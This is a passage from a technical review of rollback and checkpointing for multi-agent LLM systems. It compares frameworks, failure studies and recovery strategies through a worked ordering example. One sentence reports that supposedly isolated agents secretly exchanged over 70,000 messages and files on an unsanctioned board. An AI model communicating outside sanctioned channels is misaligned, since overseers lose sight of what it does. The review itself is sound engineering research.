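| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agents misjudged a notification in 5% of trials |

Lyu and colleagues designed every pair to conflict, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary use. In CoAgent, they aim for *serializability*, meaning that the result must match some order in which the agents could have run one after another. Mraz and colleagues consider this goal unsuitable for long tasks in which agents start other agents. Lyu and colleagues limit their guarantee to agents of equal standing, which excludes those tasks.

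The guarantee also depends on complete footprints, which must include everything a tool reads and writes, so CoAgent does not let its working agents use an unrestricted shell. When they need a new tool, a separate agent builds one with declared reads and writes. Over 71 tasks, that agent built 25 tools and the working agents completed 63 tasks, while an agent that used the shell directly completed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the tools, because the agents got cues from them about what to check.

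Once an agent finishes, CoAgent deletes the information needed to undo that agent's writes, so it cannot undo a mistake that someone notices the next day.

### Influences that no file log shows

Recording reads is difficult even when agents use ordinary tools. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus, a system that uses agents' web traffic to reconstruct what they have read. On a coding workload, it could not detect 74 per cent of reads.

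An agent can also act on the absence of something. Mraz and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches for uses of an attribute, finds none and deletes it, while another agent sees that the attribute exists and adds code that uses it. The two agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, but the program no longer works. A log of the files each agent opened may not reveal the problem, because the file that matters did not yet contain the new code. The system has to record the search itself and check later writes against it. If a later write adds a line that the search would have returned, the agent that ran the search may have acted on outdated information.

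Memory stores cause a similar problem over longer periods. Q may save a note about a price, and another agent may retrieve it weeks later. If an agent has summarised the note in the meantime, the summary must record its source, or rolling back Q will leave any mistake from the note in the summary. Many stores return only the few entries that best match a query, so adding one note can also push another out of the results, and an agent can therefore depend on a note it has never seen.

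Outside services can also carry influence between agents. If Q reserves the last part in a supplier's warehouse, P may then find it out of stock. The supplier's system connects the two events, but neither agent's log records the connection. Mraz and colleagues propose that services accept an identifier for the task behind each request, pass it on to any other services they call, and be able to undo everything done under it. Every service involved would have to cooperate.

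Information that people pass on is harder to track. If a user copies Q's answer into a conversation with P, P's log shows only a message from the user. Under Lamport's first remedy, the copied text could carry an identifier of the answer it came from, but the identifier would be lost if the user retyped the price or mentioned it in a meeting.

Running each agent in its own sandbox closes many of these routes if the isolation holds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

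## What agent frameworks save and restore

Finding every agent that depends on a mistake helps only if the system can return those agents to an earlier state. The set of state that a checkpoint restores is its *recovery boundary*, and everything outside the boundary stays as it is. If the system restores only Q's conversation, for example, the shared file still contains Q's wrong price.

### Recovery boundaries

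*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 agent systems that can return to a checkpoint and groups them by whether a checkpoint mainly covers the framework's own records, the files in a workspace or a whole sandbox. The table shows the five systems the paper studies most closely, plus Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), described in ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, and Microsoft's Agent Framework.

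| System | Points it can return to | What it restores | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The end of any step | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files, running programs, outside services |
| CrewAI | By default, the end of any task | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Google ADK | Just before any user request | State and artifacts of one session | State shared across sessions, outside services |
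| Microsoft Agent Framework | The end of any step | State of every component, pending messages and requests, shared state | Anything a custom component does not save itself |
| Hermes | Before a file change or a recognised destructive command | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | Earlier conversation, files over 10 MB, running programs |
| Cline | After a file change or terminal command | Files, task history or both | Running programs, files outside the workspace |
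| E2B | Wherever the developer requests a snapshot | Files, memory, running programs | Outside services, anything the framework stores elsewhere |

After LangGraph restores a checkpoint, it reruns every later step, including its model and tool calls. It does not restore the files those steps changed, so the files may already contain a repeated step's earlier edit.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, copy files into a version-control repository separate from the project's own. Wu and colleagues classify Claude Code with them. Hermes saves each directory at most once per turn and by default keeps 20 checkpoints per project. Suppose Hermes corrects a price list in one turn, tests it successfully in the next, and edits a manual in a third. If the user then restores the files from before the correction, the old price list comes back, but Hermes removes only the third turn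 from the conversation, which still includes the successful test of the corrected list.

Cline lets the user restore the files, the history, or both. Restoring both returns them to matching points. If the user restores only the files, the history still contains the results of edits that the files have lost. If the user restores only the history, the files contain edits that the agent has not yet made according to that history. If we treat the workspace as a process, either partial restore leaves orphan messages. A user may still want the mismatch, for example to keep a record of what failed in the agent's history, but the agent must then be told that its files have changed.

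E2B briefly pauses the whole sandbox to save it. This is the stop-everything form of coordinated checkpointing, so the saved programs and files always match. A restore starts a new sandbox from the saved copy. If the original is still running, the operator has to stop it, or two copies of the agent may both act. Saving a whole sandbox also takes more time and storage. DeltaBox makes saving and restoring faster, and Crab chooses what to save based on the effects the operating system can observe.

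### Why a saved workflow is consistent inside itself

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework divide a run into *supersteps*. The components scheduled for a superstep all finish before the next one begins. A component can be an agent, a tool call or ordinary code. Microsoft's framework saves a checkpoint at the end of each superstep, including any messages waiting for delivery in the next one.

Suppose P and Q are components of such a workflow. P sends Q a request for a price in superstep 1, Q replies in superstep 2, and P reads the reply in superstep 3.

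| Checkpoint after superstep | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | saved as pending | not yet sent |
| 2 | received | saved as pending |
| 3 | received | received |

A component can receive a message only in a superstep after the one in which it was sent. Any checkpoint that includes the receipt therefore also includes the sending, so there are no orphan messages. The checkpoint also contains messages in transit, so recovery does not lose them. The time steps of a scientific simulation provide the same kind of safe point.

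The guarantee covers only what the checkpoint contains. In Microsoft's framework, developers who write their own components must write the code that saves and restores those components' data. If Q keeps a list of quoted prices and the developer forgets to save it, the list will be empty in a new run started from the checkpoint, even though P still has a record of a quotation.

### Subagents, teammates and shared state

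When a parent agent rolls back, whether its subagent does too depends on where the system keeps the subagent's state. If the subagent is part of the same workflow and its state is in the checkpoint, it rolls back with the rest of the workflow. If its history is saved separately, it keeps its current state. The same applies to two agents working as a team.

LangGraph gives each execution history its own identifier, and a restore selects a checkpoint from one history. Suppose P and Q have separate histories, and a developer returns Q to a point before it misread the price. P's history still contains the wrong price. Independent checkpoints like these could lead to a domino effect, but only if something looked for orphans and rolled them back. The restore procedures that Wu and colleagues describe don't look for orphans, so P would more likely carry on as an undetected orphan process.

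In Google's ADK, a developer names the request to undo. If a session contains requests A, B and C, naming B undoes B and C. The rewind restores the session's own state and artifacts, but not those that belong to the user or the whole application, which agents share across sessions. If Q stored the wrong price at user level during request B, that price will remain after the rewind. Microsoft's checkpoints do include state that components share, but only within one workflow.

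ADK's instructions do not mention subagents. They say the undone requests stay in the log for later inspection, but the model no longer receives them. Any other code that reads the log must skip them too, including the code that chooses which agent acts next. Otherwise the framework might follow a handover that is no longer in the model's input. ADK updates state, artifacts and the log separately, so its instructions warn developers against rewinding an active session.

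### Recovery failures in 1,735 runs

Wu and colleagues tested how often a restore breaks what they call *execution continuity*. This requires that whatever an agent carries over from before a rollback still fits a history that could have happened without one. They used 347 task traces, 241 from Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line work, and 106 from AgentBench, which involves shell commands, databases and a simulated household. With five frameworks, this gave 1,735 runs. Each run went through four stages:

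1. The agent completed the task while the test system recorded its actions and checkpoints.
2. A language model reconstructed what each action had read, changed and depended on. It marked a state or output as relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter the outcome.
3. A checker looked for five kinds of possible failure.
4. The test system restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own method, repeated later steps where necessary, and checked whether the possible failures occurred.

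The five kinds were:

- **Incomplete state.** Something the agent needs lies outside the recovery boundary and no longer matches the checkpoint.
- **Inconsistent restore.** One restored part reflects an event that another restored part does not contain.
- **Outdated assumption.** The checkpoint relies on something outside the system that has since changed, such as a staff list from before an employee left.
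- **Divergent replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets a different result that matters.
- **Forgotten effect.** An action has had a lasting effect outside the system, but the restored agent has no record of it.

The table gives the number of runs with each failure, out of 347 per framework.

| Framework | Incomplete state | Inconsistent restore | Outdated assumption | Divergent replay | Forgotten effect |
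|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| Share of all runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

All 489 inconsistent restores occurred in Hermes and Cline, the two tools that save workspace files. LangGraph and CrewAI had none, which fits the argument that a framework can save its own state consistently at step boundaries, but this result also depends on how Wu and colleagues classify failures. If LangGraph returns to a checkpoint from before an edit and the edited file stays, they count the failure as incomplete state, because the checkpoint never included the file. But the file then contains an edit that the restored agent has not made, which is also an orphan message. The absence of inconsistent restores in LangGraph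 therefore does not mean that its agents and their files agreed after a restore.

E2B had no failures of either kind because it restores files and memory together. Half of its runs still diverged on replay. Restoring a complete snapshot does not make a model repeat the answers it gave after the snapshot, but a durable execution engine can return those answers from its record.

A divergent replay is not necessarily harmful. Wu and colleagues repeated the later steps three times and counted a run as divergent if a relevant output changed, so the count could include runs in which the agent reached an equally good result another way. They found that replays diverged more easily when the saved state did not specify something, such as the order of the steps, the conditions for success or details of the environment.

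The meaning of the saved text can also change. Across all the runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions that depended on outside circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. An agent that plans to use the price "now" and resumes a day later may use a different price. They recommend saving a specific time, version or object instead.

Some of the zeros are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute CrewAI's lack of outdated assumptions to its saving at the start of a task, but elsewhere they say it saves when a task finishes. Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few of the benchmark tasks change anything outside the test environment. Agents that send emails or make payments would probably have more.

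The figures also depend on the test design. Testing one random checkpoint per run can miss failures that another checkpoint would reveal. It can also exaggerate the problem for crashes, because recovery normally uses the latest checkpoint, which leaves fewer steps to repeat. A single model, DeepSeek-V4, ran the agents and reconstructed the events, so other models might diverge more or less often. Wu and colleagues checked the results by hand and put their method's precision at 98.7 per cent and its recall at 99.9 per cent. This is evidence that the method detects failures as they defined them, but it doesn't show how many would have harmed a user. They also turned 30 confirmed failures into attacks, all of which succeeded, but they assumed that the agent was following a malicious set of instructions.

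The study offers only indirect evidence about rollback among several agents. Its tests in LangGraph and CrewAI used one fixed workflow of an agent and its tools, so they show how an agent's state can become inconsistent with its files and with outside services. The underlying model allows for subagents, but it does not treat messages in flight as a separate part of a checkpoint and includes them only where a framework saves them with a component's state. If a rollback lost a message between two separately saved agents, the study would have no category for the loss itself.

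### Recording an action before or after it happens

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that each took an action with a lasting outside effect. Thirty made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 changed resources. They interrupted each workflow after the action but before the checkpoint update that would record it, then resumed from the latest checkpoint.

| Order | Workflows that failed | Typical failure |
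|---|---|---|
| Action first, then record | 90 of 96 | The agent repeats the action |
| Record first, then action | 93 of 96 | The agent skips an action that never took place |

A stream processor that sends emails faces the same choice. The results show that these frameworks' ordinary recovery does not close the gap, whichever order the developer chooses. They don't measure how often agents fail there in practice, because every interruption was deliberately placed in the gap. Wu and colleagues conclude that the outside service has to help, for instance by supporting transactions or recognising repeated requests, or that the system needs a durable record of effects.

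### Choosing a checkpoint

After a wrong decision, the latest checkpoint may contain the error. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved document as checkpoint A, then saves an edit that fails a required check as checkpoint B. The agent should resume from A, but only if the approval still applies and the next action is safe to repeat. Otherwise, the system should stop or ask a person.

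An agent that resumes from B may repair the document and finish successfully, so the final result may not show that B was a bad choice. Zhang and Liu therefore argue that evaluations should check the choice of checkpoint separately from the accuracy of the restore and the success of the task.

### Rollback in research on persistent agents

Research on agents that keep information between tasks has paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works by the operations they covered. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information and 200 covered writing it, but only 27 had any rollback mechanism. No work from before 2025 had one, compared with 9.5 per cent of those from 2026. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources recovery required.

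The figure of 27 is an estimate. It combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, which is the hardest and rarest of the three. When a second person classified 236 of the works, the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as including rollback. Such disagreements are far too small to explain the gap between 27 and 269. But the survey covers a selection of research, so it does not show what share of commercial products can roll back.

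Ding and colleagues also observe that work on transactions for agents deals almost entirely with single agents. They say it does not define what a rollback should do when more than one agent is involved.

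## Rolling back one agent among several

When one agent in a team has acted on false information, somebody has to decide which other agents must go back with it and how far, and deal with any effects that a rollback can't undo. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, are preparing an order for machine parts. All four can return to the start, and three have each saved one later checkpoint.

| Step | Event | Checkpoint saved afterwards |
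|---|---|---|
| 1 | B sends D a schema, a list of the fields in an order form | A |
| 2 | A reads a document that gives a false part number | |
| 3 | A sends B a specification containing that number | |
| 4 | B reads the specification | B |
| 5 | B writes a configuration file | |
| 6 | C looks up the supplier's address | C |
| 7 | C reads the configuration file | |
| 8 | C emails the supplier to order the part | |

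After step 8, somebody notices that the part number is wrong. A returns to its checkpoint from after step 1. This undoes the sending of the specification, so B needs a checkpoint from before step 4. B's checkpoint was taken later and includes the specification, so B has to return to the start. The configuration file goes back to its earlier version. C returns to its checkpoint from after step 6 if the system recorded that C read the file. Otherwise C carries on as an undetected orphan process with the wrong part number.

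Returning B to the start also undoes its sending of the schema, even though the schema was correct and B sent it before A opened the document. B's model may write a different schema the second time, so the usual rollback procedure returns D to the start too. The email stays in the supplier's inbox, but C's restored state does not include sending it, so C may send another.

D would not have to roll back if B had a better-placed checkpoint. Under Russell's rule, B would have saved its state before reading the specification, because it had already sent a message. AgentRewind, from Zhuang and colleagues, would also give B a suitable checkpoint, because it saves one at every model decision. Alternatively, B can return to the start and replay its recorded model replies, stopping just before it read the specification, which reproduces the schema exactly. The model language of Oguchi and colleagues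 reverses individual actions, so it would undo B's receipt of the specification and everything that depended on it, but not step 1.

### Six ways to respond

| Method | What it requires | Cost in the example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint checkpoints | A controller that can make all agents and their files save together | All four return to the last joint checkpoint before step 2, so C repeats step 6 | One agent's owner refuses to roll back, or the old checkpoint no longer exists |
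| Conversation-like group | Participants known in advance and a test for each | A, B and C wait for each other before anyone outside can use their results | The tests accept the wrong part number |
| Tracking with cascading rollback | A record of every message and every read | B returns to the start, and perhaps D | The record lacks a read |
| Holding outputs back | A way to delay emails and a rule for releasing them | The order reaches the supplier later | Somebody notices the mistake after the release, or the agents need the supplier's reply to continue |
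| Compensation | An action that offsets each effect | A cancellation, perhaps with a fee | The supplier has already acted, or no offsetting action exists |
| Forward repair | A notice to each affected agent | B and C check and correct their work | An agent misjudges the notice, or the original data is gone |

Joint checkpoints help only if one was taken at the right time. A checkpoint taken after step 1 would save D's work, but one taken after step 6 would contain the false specification. The agents also have to wait at each barrier for any agent in the middle of a long model call or test run, unless the system can record messages in transit.

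Putting A, B and C in a conversation-like group would have stopped the email if their tests had compared the part number with something other than the false document. C could not have written to anyone outside the group until all three had passed their tests.

A system that tracks which agents a mistake has reached can choose between rollback and repair. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a protocol that records which agent tasks depend on which. When a task fails, the system notifies downstream agents to halt, retry or replan. For instance, if one agent fails to fetch data for a shared dashboard, the system needs to notify another agent that is summarising the dashboard before that agent publishes misleading figures.

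It is harder to decide when to release an output if the system must guard against wrong decisions as well as crashes. For crashes, output commit holds an email until the state behind it is safely on disk. A mistake may not be discovered until next month, so there is no comparable point at which the email is known to be safe to send. The system therefore has to release it after a check, a person's approval or a fixed delay.

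*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* calls C's situation a *causal cascade*, an anomaly in which an operation survives although the system has aborted something it relied on. Databases can abort or compensate for such an operation afterwards. The paper argues that agent systems must instead abort it before it affects the outside world, and gives a machine-checked proof that one of its designs never leaves such an operation in place. In the example, however, nobody knows before step 8 that anything needs aborting, so this protection works only if something delays the email until someone discovers the mistake.

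### Compensation with SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts a database method called a *saga*, which divides a long task into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. Here, C would cancel the order, B would restore the old configuration, and A would withdraw the specification. The system also keeps a graph of which operations depend on which, and under what conditions, and uses it to find the smallest set of operations that need compensation, which here would not include D's schema.

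In an ordinary saga, programmers write the compensations in advance. SagaLLM has a language model write them and then validates them. A separate validation agent checks each agent's output before the system commits it and each message before it is delivered. The validator can reject an output, add clarifications or record feedback for later. Chang and Geng use a separate agent because they consider models unreliable at checking their own work. The validator might have stopped A's specification at step 3, but only if it had another source for the part number.

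Chang and Geng require the system to return to its earlier state when a sequence of operations fails. Compensation can't do that for an email to a supplier who has read it and may have started cutting metal.

Even inside the system, a compensation can damage other work. If a fifth agent has added a line to the configuration file since step 5, restoring the old file would delete that line. Mraz and colleagues require that aborting one agent not undo the effects of another. They note that researchers have studied coordinated rollback for databases, sagas and workflows separately, but not for a single agent that uses a mixture of such systems.

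The system also has to prepare for compensation at the time of the action. Ding and colleagues point out that information about how to reverse an action can't be used later unless something records it then. C, for example, would need to save the supplier's order number and the reason for the order.

### When the system should refuse

*DART* describes a system that rejects a partial rollback if later work has already used the result being rolled back. In its example, one subtask of a scheduling assistant reads three people's calendars and proposes times, and a second chooses a time and sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to be old, a framework can easily restore and repeat the first subtask, but the time in the invitations may not be on the new list.

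DART decides whether to allow a rollback as follows:

1. It identifies which occurrence of which subtask failed. If it can't, it does not attempt a partial rollback.
2. It considers only that subtask's checkpoints, at points for which people have reviewed the rules in advance.
3. It rules out any checkpoint whose restoration would contradict a completed subtask that has used the output, or would cross an effect that the rules do not allow it to undo.
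4. It restores the latest checkpoint that remains. If none remains, it reruns the whole task.

In an audit of 47 recovery events, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, seven because of outside effects and five because of later subtasks. The audit found no unsafe rollbacks and no unnecessary blocks.

DART helped most when the failed subtask had already committed some of its work. Returning to the start of the subtask failed in all of these cases, across navigation, form-filling and diagnosis tasks. In the form-filling task, DART restored a later checkpoint and repeated one action, which took a median of 1.1 seconds, while rerunning the whole task took 29 actions and 34.7 seconds. A restore built on LangGraph failed in the comparable form-filling test, where DART succeeded.

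These results apply to agents that have an explicit set of states and whose failures show up as errors, such as a timeout or a missing input. A false document causes no error. If somebody reported it, DART would rerun the whole task and would not roll back A alone, because B has used the specification. The paper describes a full rerun as always safe, but in the example it would send the supplier a second email.

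### Whether an agent can disregard a withdrawn message

Instead of rolling C back, the system could tell it to ignore what it read in the configuration file. This correction only adds text to the language model's context, where the original text can still influence the next answer. An anti-message in Time Warp, by contrast, removes the original message and makes its receiver undo the consequences.

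Zhuang and colleagues tested the effects of incomplete rollbacks by removing one part of AgentRewind at a time and repeating their engineering tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, and keeps a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Leaves the undone steps in the context | 65.9% |
| Never goes back | 62.2% |
| Keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Leaves the undone changes in the files | 43.9% |

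Leaving the rolled-back steps in the agent's context removed most of the benefit of rolling back. This result doesn't isolate the effect of outdated conclusions, because the context also described edits that the restored files no longer contained. Two of the incomplete versions of rollback did worse than never rolling back.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a simulation of five agents managing 100 cloud services. Brief network faults made the agents conclude that a working database had crashed, so they shut it down. When the recovery system restored the database but left the agents' contexts unchanged, they shut it down again. Each original failure led to an average of 6.4 further errors, compared with 0.15 when the system also removed the false conclusion and everything derived from it. The figures come from a single recorded run, and He and Yu call them illustrative.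 The comparison does not include agents that keep the false conclusion but receive a warning about it.

Another reason for caution comes from *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), which found that models can retract their own incorrect answers but seldom do. Retraction depended on whether the model's internal state represented the answer as correct, and researchers could cause or prevent it by altering that state. This finding concerns a model's own answers, and a clear notice that another agent's message was false might work better.

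Deleting the message is not always enough either. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) replaced a false detail in articles with a neutral phrase, then gave the edited articles to two models as background for writing new ones. Complete versions of the errors still appeared in the new articles, because the outside source material still contained them. In the example, A will probably open the same false document again after its rollback unless somebody removes or labels it.

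These experiments suggest that removing a withdrawn message, along with whatever the receiving agent concluded from it, is safer than asking that agent to ignore it. However, none of them measured how much a message from another agent still affects the receiver after it is marked as withdrawn.

### Whether every receiver has to go back

After a crash, every receiver of an orphan message has to roll back, because the sender may send something different next time. After a false claim, however, a receiver may have other good reasons for its conclusions. Suppose B's configuration file contains a part number and a delivery address, both from A's specification. If B also checked the address in the company's own records, only the address is still justified.

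*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to repair an agent with a long-term memory. The method starts once somebody has identified the faulty memory records. It marks everything that depends on them, but keeps any marked conclusion, plan or derived memory that also has a trusted source outside the marked set. It then deletes the faulty records and reruns only the unsupported steps that could affect the final answer.

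They tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. After each successful repair, they asked the last question again in a fresh session with the repaired memory, to see whether the error came back.

| Method | Cases repaired | Repairs that failed when tested again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Without the check for other support | 88.0% | 26.5% | 6.5 |
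| Reruns all steps that can be rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |
| A language model judges what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |

The check for other support therefore saved some work but did not improve the repairs. Without it, the method repaired slightly more cases, though it lost 1.4 per cent of the sound memories. The check is lenient, since a plan that sets a destination and a budget passes if one sound source supports the destination. The test also provides little evidence about removing derived memories, because 141 of the 143 that the method considered had other support.

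The repairs that took less work were less likely to last. More than a quarter of them failed the second test, and among those to out-of-date records, 78.1 per cent failed. On a further 50 cases, most with several faulty records, the method repaired 68 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the next best method, and only 5.9 per cent of its repairs failed later. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once.

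He and Yu propose a stricter rule. Their system first removes everything derived from the false claim. It then asks a model to rederive each removed item that had other support, using only that support. The delivery address would return if the company's records were enough to establish it, but the part number would not. This avoids keeping a whole plan just because one part of it is sound, but each attempt needs a model call, and the check on the result can be wrong.

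Both methods rely on a complete record of what supported each conclusion, but a language model's answer can depend on anything in its context, including text it does not cite. Independent support is a good reason to keep a claim, such as the address B used, but the false specification may still have influenced B's other choices. Restoring B to a checkpoint from before it read the specification, then giving it the verified address as a new input, would preserve the address and remove the specification's influence on B.

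### Keeping a lesson from undone work

A note about a failed attempt depends on events that the rollback has undone, so by the strict definition it is an orphan message. Yet in Zhuang and colleagues' tests, removing the note lowered the success rate from 87.8 to 51.2 per cent.

One of their tasks shows why. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and produce a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. AgentRewind rolled back to just before that command, so the agent kept its repairs to the library. With the note's warning about the setting, it completed the task. An agent that continued without rolling back tried to recreate the damaged files, but its versions didn't match the originals. One that restarted from the beginning lost its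 repairs each time and failed in 26 attempts.

The warning remained true after the rollback because it described how the program works. "The catalogue is finished" would have become false. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, build their recovery method around this difference. The agent's memory keeps four kinds of information:

- the goal of the task;
- what the agent has learned about its environment;
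- what earlier attempts achieved, recorded as history;
- why the latest attempt failed, and under what conditions.

The memory excludes the agent's current situation. If an agent in a simulated house took a key from a drawer before the rollback, it may remember where it found the key, but not that it is holding the key. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback has undone, the agent has to check that observation again.

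On a set of simulated science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded in 76.75 per cent of cases. The success rate was 69.37 per cent with rollback alone, 70.48 per cent with the notes alone and 67.89 per cent with neither, so most of the improvement required both.

These were all single agents. With several agents, a lesson needs the same scrutiny as any other message. If A concluded from the false document that the supplier had renamed its parts, that conclusion must be discarded, and the useful lesson is that the document is unreliable. A note about B's configuration file would also confuse B, because B's restored state predates its writing of the file.

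A recovery system can make such a note consistent by treating it as a new message from the outside world, which never rolls back. The restored agent then receives the note after its checkpoint, like an instruction from a user. C needs such a note to learn that an email has already gone to the supplier; otherwise it will act as if none had.

### The case for repairing instead

Mraz and colleagues leave open when a system should roll an agent back and when it should let the agent repair the damage. Repair needs no old checkpoint, keeps unrelated work and does not disturb agents like D. It is also the only option for the email. The tests of CoAgent's notifications suggest that models can often make such repairs.

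Rollback can also lower an agent's score. Yu and colleagues tested an earlier rollback method, GA-Rollback, on three benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3, it averaged 47.7 per cent, while an agent with no recovery method averaged 62.9 per cent. With a stronger Qwen model, the averages were 70.0 and 71.9 per cent. GA-Rollback went back about three times per task on the science benchmark, while Yu and colleagues' own method went back about once and scored higher than both alternatives. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent that always continued completed 78.7 per cent of tasks, one that restarted with notes completed 70.8 per cent, and AgentRewind completed 83.1 per cent.

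The argument for rollback is strongest when an agent has destroyed something or has stopped making progress. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which the agent had failed the same check five times in a row, then compared continuing with rolling back from identical copies of each run. Continuing rescued 8 per cent of the runs and rolling back rescued 30 per cent. The comparison is biased towards rollback because every run had already failed by continuing. Even so, the result is consistent with their finding that AgentRewind helped only modestly on short tasks and much more on longer ones.

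Repair also makes an old error more likely to return. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rerunning nearly everything reduced later failures from 26.6 to 7.1 per cent but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls may be worthwhile for an agent that places orders every day, but unnecessary for one that will never use the same memory again.

The two approaches can be combined. In the example, somebody should first contact the supplier, because the order becomes harder to cancel over time. A then returns to its checkpoint from after step 1, with a note that the document is false. B replays its recorded steps up to the point before it read the specification, so D can carry on. C has done only two things since its last checkpoint, so it loses little by going back, provided it receives a note about the email and the cancellation.
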